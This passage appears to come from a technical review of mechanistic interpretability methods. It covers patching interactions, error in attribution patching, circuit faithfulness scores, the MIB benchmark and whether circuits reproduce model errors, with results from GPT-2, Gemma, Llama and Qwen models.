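Kadu and colleagues recorded 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in three trained models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Single-site patching could in principle separate all the polynomials they considered, but the evidence it gave was weak. In 171 runs, the kind of extra term in the example showed up more than ten times as strongly, measured by its mean square, when they patched both layers at once.

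### Does a Name Mover's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues then tested whether a Name Mover's effect stays the same after an S-Inhibition Head changes. They measured the model's output for all four combinations of clean and replaced head outputs, then combined the results with the INT formula. Besides the Name Mover, this test changes only the S-Inhibition Head, whereas INT changes everything that bypasses the Name Mover.

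Across 31 combinations of heads and prompt, the Name Mover's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. This figure is an average over many replacement values. Individual changes could be larger, and the largest change in a run had a median of 17.4%.

In a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts, the change met both criteria for being small in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because they chose the original analysis after seeing the data, and because a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. Most of those heads' interactions were too close to numerical noise.

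The test also leaves out the main way these heads are thought to interact, through the Name Movers' attention. Kadu and colleagues set the Name Mover's output directly, so the other head couldn't affect it. They showed that the two outputs combine almost additively once written, but one head could still strongly affect the other's output.

The extra runs were worth doing because a model fitted to the single-site results couldn't replace them. The model's predictions of the interaction were off by a median of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for a prediction of no interaction.

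### Errors in attribution patching

Curvature also explains when attribution patching fails. This method estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the change in a component's output, $\delta$, by the gradient of the metric. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

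where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's output. For example, if the metric is $x^2$ and a patch moves $x$ from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes up the difference.

This error and INT both come from curvature, but the error depends on how the slope changes as the component itself moves, whereas INT depends on how the slope changes as the bypass moves. In the invented model, $y = 4dg$ is linear in $d$ for any fixed $g$, so attribution patching estimates D's effect exactly in both the corrupted run (0) and the clean run (4), even though INT is 4. Correcting the estimate gives a more accurate PIE or NIE, but it doesn't remove the difference between them.

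Zhang and Wang calculate the correction with one extra backward pass. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
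| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction usually helps, but a single step more than doubled the error in Pythia 410M, where the patch was too large for the approximation. Five steps fixed that problem but barely improved the approximation for factual recall in Gemma 2 9B. The metric was the log probability of the correct token, which is itself a nonlinear function of the logits, so using a logit difference instead might remove some of the error.

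Most of the relevant curvature comes from later layers. The curvature from those layers was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it, so a correction based on the neuron alone made the estimates worse.

The errors can change which heads a researcher investigates. Previous Token Head 4.11 ranked 7th by its true effect on the indirect object task but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to flag unreliable estimates. In Pythia 410M, their recommended threshold flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

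Another way to reduce the error is to take the gradient halfway between the two states, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do. This cancels the second-order error. In the $x^2$ example, the gradient at 2 is 4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in $x$ gives the exact answer of 8.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, run real patches on a small sample of components and use the errors they find to adjust the estimates for the others. This works because many errors have the same sign and recur across prompts. On single prompts in Gemma 2 9B, the method reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% compared with no correction. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate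 scores for separate components don't guarantee an accurate prediction of the effect of patching a whole circuit.

### What a nearby readout might gain

The curvature formula suggests that internal readouts have an advantage, although this is an inference and not an experimental result. Suppose a linear probe reads the residual stream immediately after M writes to it, at the same position. The probe's score is then an affine function of the stream, so INT is exactly zero, and noising and denoising give the same result. A probe a few layers later would pick up some interaction from the layers in between, but probably less than a metric at the output.

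The interaction remains in the model, though. A probe right after head 9.9 could give one stable number for how much the head writes about "Mary", but it wouldn't show whether removing the head would change the answer, because that depends on the other heads. The probe also leaves interactions before M in place. If M responds only when two earlier signals are present, its saved output already reflects both.

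*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes a similar trade-off in tracing how learned features affect one another. Its method holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear and exact. But this leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends. On the indirect object task, this simplification would miss the main function of the S-Inhibition Heads.

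Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, provide the closest experimental evidence. They traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next word, then removed the features that contributed to only one of the two. For toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. When they instead removed the features that contributed only to the next word, that word changed every time, but the score fell only to 101.8.

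The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features changed the next word 25% of the time in Gemma and had almost no effect on the probe score in Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the separation could also be automatic, because any word-only features after the probe can't affect its score.

Palit and colleagues show that a probe and an output metric can select different components, but they didn't measure INT. A direct test would record both metrics in the same four runs and compare their INT values. If the inference is right, the probe's INT should be smaller relative to its PIE and NIE than the output metric's, and should grow as the probe moves to later layers.

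## Benchmarks that score whole circuits

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by patching the outputs of all the components outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. This share is called the circuit's faithfulness, and it depends on the choice of metric, just as the score of a single patch does.

### Faithfulness

Let $m$ be the metric, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit, in which every component has its replacement value. Mueller and colleagues use this formula, with the logit difference as the metric:

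$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

This is the recovery formula with the empty circuit in place of the corrupted run, so a score of 1 means the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model.

As with recovery, a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that push against the right answer. Suppose a model's helpful components add 6 to the logit difference, its opposing components subtract 2, and the empty circuit scores 0, so the full model scores 4. A circuit with all the helpful components and none of the opposing ones has a faithfulness of 6 / 4 = 1.5. A circuit with none of the opposing components and only enough helpful ones to add 4 has a faithfulness of exactly 1, although it is missing components of both kinds.

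The formula also doesn't depend on what researchers think each component does. In the invented model that flags prices, the circuit of D and G has a faithfulness of 1. It would still score 1 if a researcher mistakenly swapped their labels and believed that G detects the price.

### Two scores for two goals

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because researchers had been testing new methods with whatever metric suited each paper. Its four main tasks are the indirect object task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with a fixed set of altered prompts, and part of the test data is hidden from people who submit methods.

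The benchmark scores a search method at several circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and MIB computes two scores from it:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that favour the right answer even more strongly than the model does.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, so it penalises any departure from the full model.

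At a given size, a circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 does better than one with 0.95 on the first score but worse on the second, because its faithfulness is 0.5 away from the model's value of 1, while the other circuit's is 0.05 away.

The same reversal occurs between real methods. The table covers the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Its CPR scores come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results of a competition based on MIB.

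| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of components, with averaged gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Attribution patching of connections, with averaged gradients | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The methods rank in opposite order on the two scores. The test set has only 50 questions, so the small differences may not be reliable. The two columns can't describe the same circuits, because a set of circuits can't have a CPR above 1 plus its CMD. The table therefore compares search methods, not individual circuits.

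Both scores also give little weight to very small circuits, which are usually the ones researchers hope to explain. Circuits with up to 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the range of circuit sizes. A method that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model would get a CMD of 0.75, because the score is calculated using a straight line between the results at 50% and 100%. Random circuits score 0.68 to 0.75.

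### Which search methods do best

The best method on average was attribution patching of connections, with gradients averaged over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across 11 combinations of model and task. Methods that select whole components usually scored worse on CMD. MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections, so including one uses up much of the size limit.

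Patching each connection exactly was not reliably better than estimating its effect. On the indirect object task, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen, where the best estimates scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it 81% of the time, compared with 28% for exact patching. They suggest that exact patching sometimes did worse because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

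In the 2025 competition, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from four methods, which raised the CPR for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the method with the best average in MIB. Both had a CMD of 0.03. A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as GPT-2 does. A high CPR is useful for finding what supports an answer, but it isn't evidence that a circuit describes the model more accurately. Another team did well on CMD by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data.

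### Testing what a state represents

MIB's second track comes closer to testing a label. A researcher proposes a variable that the model computes, such as whether to carry a one in addition, and says which part of an internal state holds it. The benchmark patches that part and checks whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.

For example, "17 + 25" requires a carry and "30 + 47" doesn't. If a patch from the second sum into the first transfers only the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed variable is the position of the correct option. The source prompt has different letters and a different correct position, so the expected output depends on whether the patch copies the position or the answer letter.

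The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the researchers patched | Position of the correct option | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected dimensions of the original state | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
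| The whole state | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |

The directions trained by distributed alignment search did best overall. This is unsurprising, since it is the only method that uses the hypothesis to construct its directions. Across the tasks, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than the dimensions of the original state. In the competition, one team improved on these results with non-linear transformations of the states.

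The results support the position variable but give little support for the carry, where Gemma's results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry, or may store it in a form these methods can't find. An output metric can therefore provide evidence against a proposed step, if the prompts are chosen so that the step would lead to a distinctive answer.

The S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small carry both the identity and the position of the repeated name. When each whole head had to be assigned to one signal or the other, the best fit put position in heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and identity in head 8.10. Trained directions within the heads fit better, so the two signals aren't cleanly separated by head.

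### How the replacement changes the score

MIB uses a fixed set of altered prompts partly because earlier faithfulness scores depended heavily on how researchers replaced the activations outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%. They varied whether they replaced whole components or single connections, whether the replacement values were averages or states from another prompt, and whether they treated the circuit as active at every token or only at specified ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific connections at specific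 tokens, had a median score well above 100%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave their circuit substantially higher scores. On some prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

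Miller and colleagues also show that the correct circuit can depend on the kind of replacement. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about each token's position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing this information with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the connection appears unnecessary. Setting it to zero destroys the information, and the connection becomes essential. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model but recovered the circuit perfectly once the answer key was based on the same kind of replacement as the search.

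This explains much of the variation in faithfulness scores, but the measure is still useful. A researcher who wants to include the steps that predict a name will come next could replace activations with zeros, while one who wants to study only the choice between two names could replace them with averages over similar sentences. Researchers need to state which of these they are studying when they report a score.

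### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

A circuit might match the model's average performance but fail to explain its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by separating the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong, then measuring how often the circuit makes the same choice as the model in each group.

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. The table shows the results for four circuits when the researchers replaced everything outside each circuit with averages.

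| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Removing connections one by one | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Learning which connections to remove | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There were only two names to choose from, so a circuit that failed to reproduce one of the model's errors gave the right answer. The circuits did this on 58% to 89% of the prompts that the model got wrong. These failures barely affect an average, because the errors that the first circuit misses make up only 0.75% of all prompts. The choice between KL divergence and logit difference doesn't explain them, since the search for each of the other three circuits used KL divergence from the full model.

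The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them poorly. On the harder science questions, Gemma answered 38.4% of the examples used to find its circuits incorrectly, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the correct choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. In one search on the indirect object task, giving errors half of the total weight raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered it on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

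Errors may also be harder to reproduce because the model tends to choose wrong answers by small margins, so a small change can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers that the model had chosen by similar margins. With margins matched, one Llama circuit's agreement on correct answers to the harder science questions fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. Small margins can therefore explain the gap in some settings, but a gap remained for every circuit on the indirect object task.

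Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-found circuit was missing. They added 63 outputs of particular heads at particular positions and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the logits towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, so the improvement wasn't just a general bias towards wrong answers.

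Some of the missing information came from the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced the object with "snack" in the states read by the added heads, changing "gave a bone to" to "gave a snack to". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors the larger circuit had newly reproduced. When they held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The signal from these heads therefore depends partly on the object, which should be irrelevant. The label "S-Inhibition" is thus incomplete, even though a circuit that ignored the object had a faithfulness of 0.956.

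The 63 additions that improve the circuit also make it much harder to describe. The finding comes from one circuit in an old, small model, so the gap may not appear elsewhere. On a task about documenting Python functions, one circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

### Different connections, same computation

The opposite mistake is to treat two circuits as different mechanisms because they contain different parts. Makou and colleagues tested this with their 75 circuits for copying a sequence, where the token after "A B C D … A B C" should be "D". In each of five models, they had extracted three circuits for each of four ranges of word frequency and three for a mixture.

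In Pythia 1.4B, most of the difference between circuits for different frequency ranges came from the search itself rather than from specialisation. Two circuits for different ranges shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections, while two extractions for the same range shared only 38.5%.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. On average, the added connections improved results in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in the condition they came from, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly in their own condition. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit.

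They also swapped internal states between frequency ranges, and the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence about the earlier steps, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. Better evidence is that the heads known to carry out copying were mostly in the common core. In Pythia 1B, the core included every head classified as an induction head.

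The test can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. Other experiments confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two jobs. In those six, connections specific to one job gave no benefit on the other.

Scoring a circuit by its components can lead to a different conclusion than scoring it by its individual connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. In Pythia 1.4B, scoring the common core this way raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The coarser score makes an incomplete circuit look nearly complete and hides that several different sets of connections could complete it. Different circuits can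 be one mechanism, but the evidence for this comes from testing them on each other's prompts with only the selected connections kept.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) compared how important each connection in Gemma 2 2B was for 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. The importance rankings formed distinct groups depending on which operand was longer, and swapping the operands could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun takes these results as evidence that the model doesn't treat addition as commutative. The accuracy gap makes that plausible, but running each group's circuit on the other group's problems would test more directly whether the computations differ.

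### The case for a common score

A single output metric is still useful for comparing methods of finding circuits. If every team designed its own internal readout, nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better method or an easier test. Researchers would also have to build a readout for each model and already know which step to measure. A common score allowed the 2025 competition to compare methods from different teams on the same hidden prompts. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no metric is perfect, and chose the logit difference based on Zhang and Nanda's experiments.

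That argument supports using faithfulness to compare search methods, but not using a high score to confirm the labels given to a circuit's parts. Matching the output shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour under the chosen replacement. Several circuits with different parts, or the same circuit with different labels, can do so equally well.

Benchmarks could test more and still produce comparable results. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers at a fixed series of circuit sizes, which any team could do with the existing prompts. They think a good explanation must reproduce the model's errors, but that reproducing them is not sufficient. MIB's track for causal variables tests individual steps more directly, but it currently excludes every prompt that the model gets wrong.
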